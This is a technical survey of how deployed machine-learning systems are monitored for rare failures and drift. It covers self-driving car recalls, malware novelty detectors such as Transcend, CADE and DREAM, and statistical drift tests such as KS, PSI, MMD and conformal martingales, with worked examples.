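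In San Francisco on March 23, 2023, a self-driving car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the front would keep moving forward and the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing down, so the car braked too late.

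Here neither the object nor its pose was unusual. Cruise told Autoblog (2023) that its software had recognised that the bus could bend. Its prediction failed because the software relied too heavily on an assumption about something it could no longer observe.

A Waymo collision on May 8, 2026 involved nearly the opposite mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes how the car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, but did not stay stopped after something blocked its view of the officer.

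### Hazards the car recognised

Some failures happen even when the car has identified the hazard. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, though no collisions resulted. The software had wrongly calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the planning stage prioritized clearing the way over waiting.

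Planning also failed on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in Phoenix in April 2026 on which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards in its planning, or both. Cones and signs are common objects, but the software has to interpret what their arrangement means.

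### What a novelty score could catch

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score based on an object's appearance is best suited to new classes, such as a loose tyre when the software has no class for tyres. It may also rise for a familiar object in an unusual pose, like the towed pickup. But vehicles appear at many angles in ordinary traffic, so a threshold low enough to flag that pickup might also flag many harmless turning cars. The score would probably miss the articulated bus and the school buses, because they looked normal.

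None of the incidents above is a clear case of a new class. Even in Tempe, the software's list of classes included both pedestrians and bicycles. But the sample is tiny and comes from only three companies, so it doesn't show that new classes are harmless. Lidar and radar may also prevent some crashes involving new classes by helping cars avoid objects they cannot classify.

Errors in motion prediction require a different monitor, which compares each prediction with what the object does next. Suppose a car predicts that a towed pickup travelling at 10 metres per second will move in the direction it points, 20 degrees away from the lane. After one second, the pickup should have moved 3.4 metres to the side. If it is still in the lane, the prediction was clearly wrong.

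The correct answer for this check arrives within a second and needs no human labeller, whereas a malware scanner may wait months for a label. This makes the check an inexpensive way to find bad predictions across a fleet. It is less useful for preventing a particular crash, because the car may be too close to stop by the time the error is obvious. It also would not reveal a planning error, such as driving into flood water when the car's information was correct.

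### Tests on road scenes

Researchers have mostly tested road anomaly detection on still photographs. A common design uses a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities, to score how unfamiliar each pixel of a new photograph is. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) pastes unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes scenes and also uses real photographs of small items left on roads. Pasting easily produces many examples, but a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead of to the object.

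*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. One of its test sets has 100 images with unfamiliar objects, such as animals and odd vehicles, anywhere in the scene. On this set, the well-known baseline that uses the classifier's top probability scored 28% for area under the precision-recall curve. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it also flagged 72% of the ordinary ones. *RbA* (2023), which flags pixels that fit none of the known classes and trains with example outliers, scored 94% and wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary pixels at the same detection rate.

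That is a large improvement, but a car's cameras take many frames a second, and most of them show nothing unfamiliar. A monitor that wrongly flagged even 5% of ordinary pixels would need to group the flagged pixels into objects and check that each object appeared in successive frames before raising an alarm.

*CODA* (2022) tests detectors that draw a box around each object. Its 1,500 real driving scenes each contain about four odd objects, which are either from new classes or strange examples of known ones, such as an overturned truck. Detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of no more than 12.8%, a measure of how many of the objects they find and how well the boxes fit.

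These tests measure whether software notices strange objects. They are of little use for finding mistakes about movement or right of way, such as those involving the bus in San Francisco and the school buses. Software could do well on all three benchmarks and still have the faults that led to most of the recalls described here.

### How companies watch their fleets

Cars record far more than anyone can review, so companies use triggers, which are rules for saving a short recording when something odd happens. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described 221 triggers. Some fired when radar and cameras disagreed, and others when detections flickered on and off. A trigger for changes in an object's classification would have fired repeatedly in the seconds before the Tempe crash. The same trigger might have exposed the fault on earlier drives, although saving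 a recording would not have stopped the car.

Disagreement between two sensors or models reveals an error without needing labels, because at least one of them must be wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from the same data, so a second system is most useful for monitoring when it works differently from the first.

A second system can also act in time to prevent a crash. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. According to the NTSB, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

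Companies can also test new software silently by giving it the same sensor data as the model driving the car, but no control. Engineers then look at cases where the two would have acted differently. Tesla calls this shadow mode. Such a trial might have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault, since the old software would have stayed stopped where the new version set off. But a trial during the summer holidays would have included few school buses. A silent trial also cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the new model's actions.

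The main difficulty is that each kind of odd scene is rare, although odd scenes as a group are not. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A fleet would then meet an odd scene about every 10,000 miles, but a million-mile trial would include only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Driving the same roads repeatedly does not solve this. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

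### Collision reports and recalls

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cruise reported its bus collision the next day. According to NHTSA, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise after two such reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise filed a recall three weeks later.

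Crash reports do not cover dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. The regulator's investigation into the school bus incidents began with media stories, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo, also cites 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

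Companies can recall self-driving cars by updating their software, and they seldom bring the cars back to a garage. Cruise updated its software two days after the bus collision and filed the recall report nine days after that. Waymo had finished updating all 444 affected cars by January 12, 2024, about a month before it filed its report on the towed pickup. Some recalls instead restrict where cars may drive. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it worked on a lasting fix.

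Sending an update to every car is easier than showing that it works. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. The number of incidents alone is weak evidence against the fix, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the fixed software has been in use for much longer.

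Human review of doubtful cases can also fail, as it did in at least one later incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

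The roadworks fix has worked less well. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by June 29, 2026, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. None caused a collision. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed a new recall on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

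### Whether monitoring finds rare cases before a crash

The school-bus fault is the best published example of monitoring that found a problem before anyone was hurt. Waymo's field monitoring picked up an incident on September 22, 2025, which engineers later identified as the first known case. They found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and on October 30, 38 days after the first known case, the company decided to release a fix early. By then, police had begun issuing citations. Monitoring did not prevent the dangerous behaviour, and luck may partly explain why there were no collisions.

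Waymo also restricted freeway driving in April and May 2026 before any reported collision in a construction zone. In the cases of the towed pickup, the articulated bus and the police officer, a crash revealed the fault.

These cases cannot show what share of rare problems monitoring finds in time. A fault that engineers fix during a silent trial may never appear in a recall report, so the public record probably makes monitoring look worse than it is. Outsiders could estimate this share only if companies published the faults they found before release as well as those they found on the road.

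## Flagging malware from families the detector has never seen

Several monitors try to spot malware from new families as it arrives, by measuring how poorly each file fits the classes in the training data. If a file fits poorly, they can reject the detector's verdict, meaning they withhold it and send the file to an analyst or a slower test.

### Comparing a file with its predicted class

Transcend, a monitor that Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, checks each verdict by a method called conformal evaluation. Barbero and colleagues later revised it under the name Transcendent. Both versions start with a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less a file resembles a given class. It could be the file's distance from the class average, for example. The monitor computes this score for a set of labelled calibration files, and then for each new file:

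p-value for a class = calibration files in the class that score at least as high as the new file / all calibration files in the class

The new file's credibility is its p-value for the class the detector predicted. Its confidence is 1 minus its highest p-value for any other class.

Suppose ten benign calibration apps have these nonconformity scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.24, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70

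The detector labels two new apps benign. The first scores 0.18, and five of the ten calibration apps score at least that high, so its credibility is 0.5. The second scores 0.50, and only one calibration app scores at least that high, so its credibility is 0.1. If the threshold for benign verdicts is 0.25, the monitor accepts the first verdict and quarantines the second app.

Suppose the second app is also less like malware than any of the malicious calibration files. Its p-value for the malicious class is 0, so its confidence is 1. The app resembles neither class, as malware from a new family might, but someone who checked only the confidence would think the benign verdict was safe.

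Each class gets its own threshold. To set the thresholds, Barbero and colleagues tried random combinations on the calibration data and, among those that rejected fewer than 15% of apps, kept the one with the highest F1 on accepted verdicts.

The original Transcend retrains the detector once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the dataset studied. One faster version sets aside a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another, which took about 36 hours, divides the training data into ten parts and builds ten detectors, each calibrated on a different part. It accepts a verdict only if more than half of the detectors would accept it.

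### Transcendent's five-year test

Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated the Drebin detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. The collection held 259,235 apps, about 10% of them malicious. (The original test of Transcend had joined two different datasets to imitate drift, which made the drifted apps unusually easy to spot.) These are the average F1 scores over the 48 test months:

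| Verdicts | One calibration set | Ten sets with a majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All verdicts, no rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Accepted, using credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Accepted, using credibility and confidence | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Accepted, using the detector's probabilities | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Rejected, using credibility | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Rejecting some apps made the remaining verdicts far more accurate, but the share rejected started near 15% and rose as the detector aged. Rejections averaged 26 a day, or nearly a fifth of incoming apps.

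The F1 of 0.00 means that the detector misclassified all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, but F1 ignores benign apps that a detector correctly passes. At 26 a day, about 38,000 apps were rejected over four years, and the whole five-year collection contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 11,000 of the rejected apps were benign. Drebin had probably labelled most of these correctly, because it wrongly flagged only about 3,200 benign apps in four years in the *TESSERACT* test on almost the same apps.

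The poor result for probabilities is also puzzling. The nonconformity score in this test was based on how close an app was to the detector's boundary between malicious and benign, so within one predicted class, credibility from a single calibration set ranks apps in the same order as the detector's probability normally would. With a separate threshold for each class, either measure could reject the same apps. Much of the gap between credibility and probability may therefore come from how well the threshold search worked on each scale.

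Another weakness of a score based on the boundary is that it gives high credibility to an app from a new family that falls far from the boundary on the benign side, even if the app barely resembles other benign apps.

### How CADE learns a distance

Yang, Guo and colleagues argue in *CADE* that Transcend depends on a good measure of dissimilarity, which is hard to choose by hand when files have thousands of features. CADE learns the measure from labelled training files with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. In one experiment, CADE compressed 1,340 features into seven numbers.

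An ordinary autoencoder learns only to rebuild its inputs. CADE's is contrastive, meaning that it also learns from pairs of files to place members of the same class close together and members of different classes far apart. Training minimises:

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average over pairs of [(1 − u) · d² + u · max(0, m − d)²]

Here x is a file's features, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and d is the distance between the compressed versions of two files. The label u is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't, and λ sets the weight of the pair term. Suppose the margin m is 10 and two files are 4 apart. If they belong to the same family, they add 16 to the pair term, so training pulls them together. If they belong to different families, they add 36, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 10 apart and add nothing.

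After training, CADE finds the centre of each class and the distance of every training file from its own class's centre. Some classes are more spread out than others, so it scales distances by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get this, it measures how far each training file's distance is from the median distance, takes the median of those gaps and multiplies it by a constant. A new file's score for a class is:

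score = |distance to the class centre − median distance in the class| / MAD of the class

CADE flags a file as drifted if its score is above 3.5 for every class. Suppose family A has a median distance from its centre of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, while family B has a median of 4 and a MAD of 1. A file that is 5 from A's centre and 7 from B's gets scores of 6 and 3. CADE does not flag it, because the file could be an outlying member of the more scattered family B. If the file were 9 from B's centre, its scores would be 6 and 5, and CADE would flag it.

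Analysts then inspect the flagged files in order, starting with those farthest from their nearest centre.

### Tests with held-out families

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families. They left one family out of training, put it in the test set with later samples of the other seven, and repeated this for each family. The averages were:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Files inspected per new-family file |
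| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

In this table, precision is the share of inspected files that came from the new family, and recall is the share of the new family that the analyst found. CADE also averaged an F1 of 0.96 on network attacks, compared with 0.65 for Transcend. The ordinary autoencoder used the same distance rule as CADE, so CADE's lead over it is good evidence that the contrastive training helped.

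High precision was easier to reach in this test because new families were common in it. If a monitor catches 96% of files from new families and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 96% of its flags are correct when new families make up 20% of the files. Fewer than half of its flags would be correct if new families made up only 0.9%, which was the share of unseen families among EMBER2024's malicious test files.

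CADE did worst when the held-out family was FakeInstaller. Finding every FakeInstaller sample meant accepting a precision of 82%, because CADE also flagged many new variants of two known families. Yang and colleagues counted these as mistakes, but some might be worth an analyst's time, as the later versions of Airpush would have been.

A test with the security company Blue Hexagon used 20,613 malicious Windows files from 395 families. Yang and colleagues trained CADE on only the largest families and tested it on the following month's files:

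| Families in training | New families in the test | New families detected | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 165 | 161 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 160 | 153 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 155 | 140 | 0.87 |

Transcend's F1 with 15 training families was 0.76. CADE's results got worse as the number of known families grew, mainly because adding families also added strange variants of them. A working product would have to be trained on far more than 15 families, and this test gives little idea of how CADE would perform with that many.

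### Explaining a flag to an analyst

An analyst who receives a flagged file needs to know what is unusual about it. CADE looks for a small set of features that account for the file's distance from its nearest family. It takes the training file closest to that family's centre, copies some of its feature values into the flagged file, and measures how much closer the flagged file gets to the centre. An optimisation procedure searches for the features that bring it closest while keeping the set small.

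Yang and colleagues tried this on FakeDoc, a family that signs victims up to paid services by text message. For one FakeDoc app, the nearest known family was GingerMaster, and CADE selected 42 features out of more than 1,000. Many of these involved reading, writing and sending texts, and another was permission to disable the lock screen, which lets the app send paid texts while the phone is locked. The selected features fit published descriptions of how the two families differ.

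Across all the FakeDoc apps, replacing the selected features cut the average distance to the nearest centre from 5.4 to 0.07, while replacing random features barely changed it. This confirms that the selected features matter to CADE's distance. It is weaker evidence that they help analysts, who would still have to read about 45 of them per app. Yang and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and did not measure whether they made analysts faster.

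### New malware that looks benign to CADE

CADE's Android test with held-out families contained no benign apps. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) applied CADE's training method to data in which about 90% of the apps were benign, and found that it often placed new malware near benign software. In one example, they trained the autoencoder on benign apps and two malware families, then tested it on a third family, Admogo. It placed about half of the Admogo apps in or near the benign region.

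CADE's loss helps to explain this, because it treats two malware families as no more alike than a malware family and a benign app. Its training does not encourage it to place new malware near other malware, and most of its training files are benign. Chen and colleagues address this with hierarchical contrastive learning, which treats different malware families as weakly similar.

The Admogo picture shows only one new family, and it is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. But it illustrates a serious problem. A new family that CADE places among benign apps gets a low drift score, and if the detector also classifies it as benign, nobody has a reason to inspect it.

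### Checking drift with the detector's own predictions

CADE's autoencoder is separate from the detector it monitors. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) argues that the autoencoder may therefore ignore the patterns the detector relies on. A file could look ordinary to the autoencoder but differ in the one feature that decides the detector's verdict. It could also look strange in ways that don't affect the verdict.

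DREAM keeps the autoencoder but runs the detector on both the original file and the rebuilt version. If the autoencoder has captured what matters about the file, the two predictions should agree. The drift score is the detector's uncertainty about the original file plus a measure of how much the two predictions disagree. DREAM also trains some of the numbers in the autoencoder's compressed version of the file to represent named behaviours, such as remote control or stealthy downloading, so that an analyst can read and correct them.

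He and colleagues repeated the held-out-family test on two Android datasets, with three detectors that used different kinds of features. DREAM's average AUROC was 12% higher than Transcendent's on one dataset and 11% higher on the other. It was 16% and 8% higher than CADE's. CADE did about as well as DREAM with the simplest features, the kind used in the original CADE paper, but worse with more complex ones.

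They also tested how well each score picked out a detector's mistakes when it only had to label apps malicious or benign. These are the AUROC figures:

| Drift score | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | Average, 2016–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector's probability | 63% | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| Transcendent | 73% | 59% | 60% | 66% |
| CADE | 72% | 74% | 49% | 65% |
| DREAM | 75% | 87% | 76% | 79% |

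On average, Transcendent and CADE were hardly better than the detector's own probability, and by 2020 CADE was no better than chance. Yang and colleagues designed CADE mainly to find new families, which is easier than this task. But this task is closer to what a company needs from rejection, because a file from a new family doesn't cause a wrong verdict if the detector already catches it.

DREAM can also use an analyst's corrections to retrain the detector and the monitor together. On the older dataset with the simplest features, it reached 90% accuracy in naming families with 20 labelled samples, while ordinary retraining needed 100. Part of this difference arises because DREAM also receives a list of a family's usual behaviours when an analyst names that family. Somebody has to compile these lists beforehand.

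### Whether rejection stays reliable

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran a broader test that covered ten Android malware detectors and four versions of Transcendent, but not DREAM. They trained on apps from 2021, retrained every month on 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. At the start of each month, they set a rejection threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

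Rejection lowered the F1 of the accepted verdicts for most detectors. This can happen even when a monitor removes many mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 10 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.71. A monitor then rejects 30 verdicts, of which 10 are missed malware and 20 are correct. F1 falls to 0.67 if the 20 correct verdicts are malware detections, but rises to 0.75 if they are for benign apps.

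All four versions of Transcendent raised F1 with monthly budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. This supports Barbero and colleagues' main result on newer apps, although F1 again does not measure the downside of rejecting harmless apps. CADE's drift scores did badly because the detector's mistakes were concentrated among apps with low scores, the opposite of what CADE assumes. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that new malware can land among benign apps.

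F1 trended downwards for every method, at every labelling budget and in every repeated run, even with monthly retraining. But the decline depended heavily on the data. It was mild on the apps that Barbero and colleagues had used and absent on two other datasets. The method with the highest F1 was never the one whose confidence scores best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so a team that chooses a detector by F1 alone may get confidence scores that are a poor basis for rejection.

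All of these tests used malware as it was released. Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that deliberate attacks can sometimes defeat a detector and its drift monitor together, but that attacks that work on the detector alone often work differently on the pair.

### What rejection costs

Every rejected file needs another decision. If an analyst spends half an hour on each, 26 rejections a day take 13 hours. An average company can examine an estimated 80 or so files a day, so this is manageable, but the test stream was only a small sample of the apps in circulation. A vendor that receives 300,000 files a day and rejects 15% of them would have 45,000 to examine. To stay within 80 a day, it could reject only about one file in 3,750.

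Rejection also delays files. If a monitor rejects 100 files a day and analysts clear 80, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a month it holds 600 files, and a newly rejected file waits more than a week. Some of those files will be harmless updates that people need for their work.

New benign programs can take up much of the queue, because a drift score may flag them as readily as it flags new malware. In its five-year test, Transcendent quarantined at least 11,000 benign apps, which was at least 4% of all the benign apps. That is well above the usual 1% limit on false positives, and a long quarantine affects someone waiting for a program much as a false positive would.

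Teams can reduce rejections by setting the thresholds differently. Barbero and colleagues also tried rejecting as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data. Rejections then stayed below 10% throughout the test, but F1 on the accepted verdicts fell as the detector aged. *DRMD* (2025) instead trains a detector to label each file malicious, label it benign or reject it. The detector learns when to reject from a rejection penalty set by its designers, who tested three penalty sizes.

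A rejected case does not always need an analyst. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a website that could ask for proof of identity when it accepts the detector's verdict that an account is fake, and set only a simple puzzle when it rejects that verdict. For malware, a sandbox could examine rejected files first. Yang and colleagues suggest grouping similar flagged files so that an analyst inspects only a few from each group. This should work well for a family like Dnotua, which arrived in large numbers, but less well for the many families with only a few files.

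Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the detector is getting worse, and possibly as a trigger for retraining. The rate can be measured immediately, without labels, but a wave of harmless new software can also raise it.

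## Tests for a change in the whole data stream

A rising rejection rate can show that a stream has changed, but it depends on a monitor that judges files one at a time. Another approach compares recent inputs, as a group, with older ones. This can detect a change even when no single input looks strange, such as when a well-known malware family's share of the traffic triples.

The monitor keeps a reference set, usually data from the training period, and collects new inputs into batches, such as one day's files. A two-sample test measures how much a batch differs from the reference set and gives a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. At the 5% significance level, the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

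### Four ways to compare two sets of inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. It uses the share of inputs whose value is at most z:

KS statistic = the largest gap, over all z, between this share in the reference set and in the batch

If 60% of the reference files are no larger than 1 MB but only 45% of today's files are, the statistic is at least 0.15. With 200 files today and a much larger reference set, chance alone produces a statistic above about 0.096 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm.

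The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check their credit models, divides a feature's values into bins. If pᵢ is the share of the reference set in bin i and qᵢ is the share of the batch, then:

PSI = the sum, over all bins, of (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A bin that holds 10% of the reference set and 20% of the batch adds 0.069 to the population stability index (PSI). By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means substantial change. These cut-offs do not correspond to any fixed false alarm rate.

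Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together, so it can detect a change in how features combine even if each one looks the same on its own. It starts with a similarity between two inputs, such as e^(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

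Without drift, files in the batch resemble reference files about as much as they resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the monitor pools the batch and reference files, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original.

The fourth method trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each set, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its predictions should be no better than chance. With 200 held-out inputs, half old and half new, it would have to classify at least 113 correctly for the change to be significant at the 5% level. An analyst can also examine the inputs it most confidently labels as new to see what the change looks like.

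### False alarms from repetition

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on about 5% of drift-free batches. If a team runs 14 independent tests a day, one for each feature, the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The team therefore gets at least one false alarm on about 51% of drift-free days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 tests, each one uses a level of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% a day whether or not the features are related. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. In the KS example, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.096 to about 0.126. The correction covers only one day's tests, so at 5% a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still about 79%.

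### Raw inputs or the model's outputs

An early comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used two sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers altered the test images by, for example, adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class. They then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. These are some of the averages over all the changes:

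| What the test compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels (KS tests) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's class probabilities (KS tests) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's chosen classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old and new images, using a trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's class probabilities worked best, perhaps partly because of the Bonferroni correction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so each raw-pixel test has to use a significance level of 0.000016, while each test on the ten class probabilities can use 0.005. The researchers were surprised that separate tests on each number did about as well as MMD on all of them together.

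Testing a classifier's outputs for change is convenient because every classifier already produces them. But such a test cannot reveal a new malware family that the detector scores like harmless software. Rabanser and colleagues say their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks.

Changes that affected few images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the test on class probabilities detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. The tests also detected harmless changes. One classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from half of a full circle of angles, then given photographs taken from the other half. The tests flagged the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They even flagged the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, apparently because the sixes in the two parts slant slightly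 differently.

### Why PSI is noisy in small batches

Random variation makes a batch's share in each bin a little too high or too low. These errors do not cancel in PSI, because every bin's contribution is zero or positive. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, give the approximate distribution of PSI without drift, for B bins, n reference inputs and m inputs in the batch. It is a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Its average is therefore:

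expected PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and a very large reference set, the expected PSI from noise alone is 0.18 for a batch of 50, 0.045 for a batch of 200 and 0.0009 for a batch of 10,000. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore barely above the average noise for a batch of 50, but more than 200 times the average noise for a batch of 10,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) criticises fixed thresholds for raising too many alarms with small samples and too few with large ones. A better threshold depends on the batch size and the number of bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 inputs in the smaller set before relying on thresholds from the chi-square distribution, and at least five expected inputs in every bin.

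### A 2026 study of false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing each day's batch from the reference data, and repeated this five times. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm:

| Test | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 |
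| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI above 0.2, ten bins | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| KS, 5% level | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD, 5% level | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The PSI result for batches of 50 matches the chi-square formula. Each feature has about a 35% chance of a PSI above 0.2, so with 14 independent features at least one would exceed it almost every day. Small batches can be even noisier than the formula predicts, however. For batches of 100, it predicts about 7 alarm days, and Singh found 29. Rare values in some features may have left bins nearly empty, where the formula is inaccurate.

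The results for the other tests are less reliable. Fourteen independent KS tests at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 15 days in 30, and a single test on about 1.5. Repeated values in the data make KS tests less likely to raise an alarm, which may partly explain why they gave fewer than expected. Repeated values do not explain why MMD, whose p-value comes from random splits, also averaged well below 1.5.

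The detailed tables in Singh hardly support the paper's claim that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms. The corrected and uncorrected rows for KS and MMD are identical at every batch size. The corrected significance level was about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7 rather than 14.

Singh also added drift to one feature, age. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days, while MMD with default settings missed almost all of the drift. KS may not be better in general, because the study covers only one dataset and a change in a single feature favours tests that examine features separately.

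### Betting against the absence of drift

Checking every hour instead of every day gives an ordinary test more chances to raise a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running score that people can check as often as they like.

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the next input will look unusual. The odds are fair as long as there is no drift, so the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality limits how often its score can grow large:

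chance that the score ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

If 1,000 such gamblers each stop on reaching 100 units, fair bets keep their expected total at 1,000 units, so on average no more than ten of them can reach 100. A monitor that raises an alarm at a score of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

Conformal test martingales use this idea with ranks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, compute a p-value much as Transcendent does, but rank the n-th input against all n inputs so far:

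p = (number of more unusual inputs + θ × number of equally unusual inputs) / n

The second number includes the new input, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Without drift, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If new inputs become more unusual, small p-values become more common. One way to bet on small p-values is to multiply the score by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when there is no drift.

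Here is a short run with invented p-values, for a monitor that has already ranked several hundred reference files. The files change after the fourth one:

| New file | p-value | Factor (1.5 − p) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.54 |
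| 8 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 3.61 |

The second file looked slightly unusual by chance, but the score soon fell again. If every later file had a p-value of 0.06, the score would pass 100 at file 18, the fourteenth file after the change.

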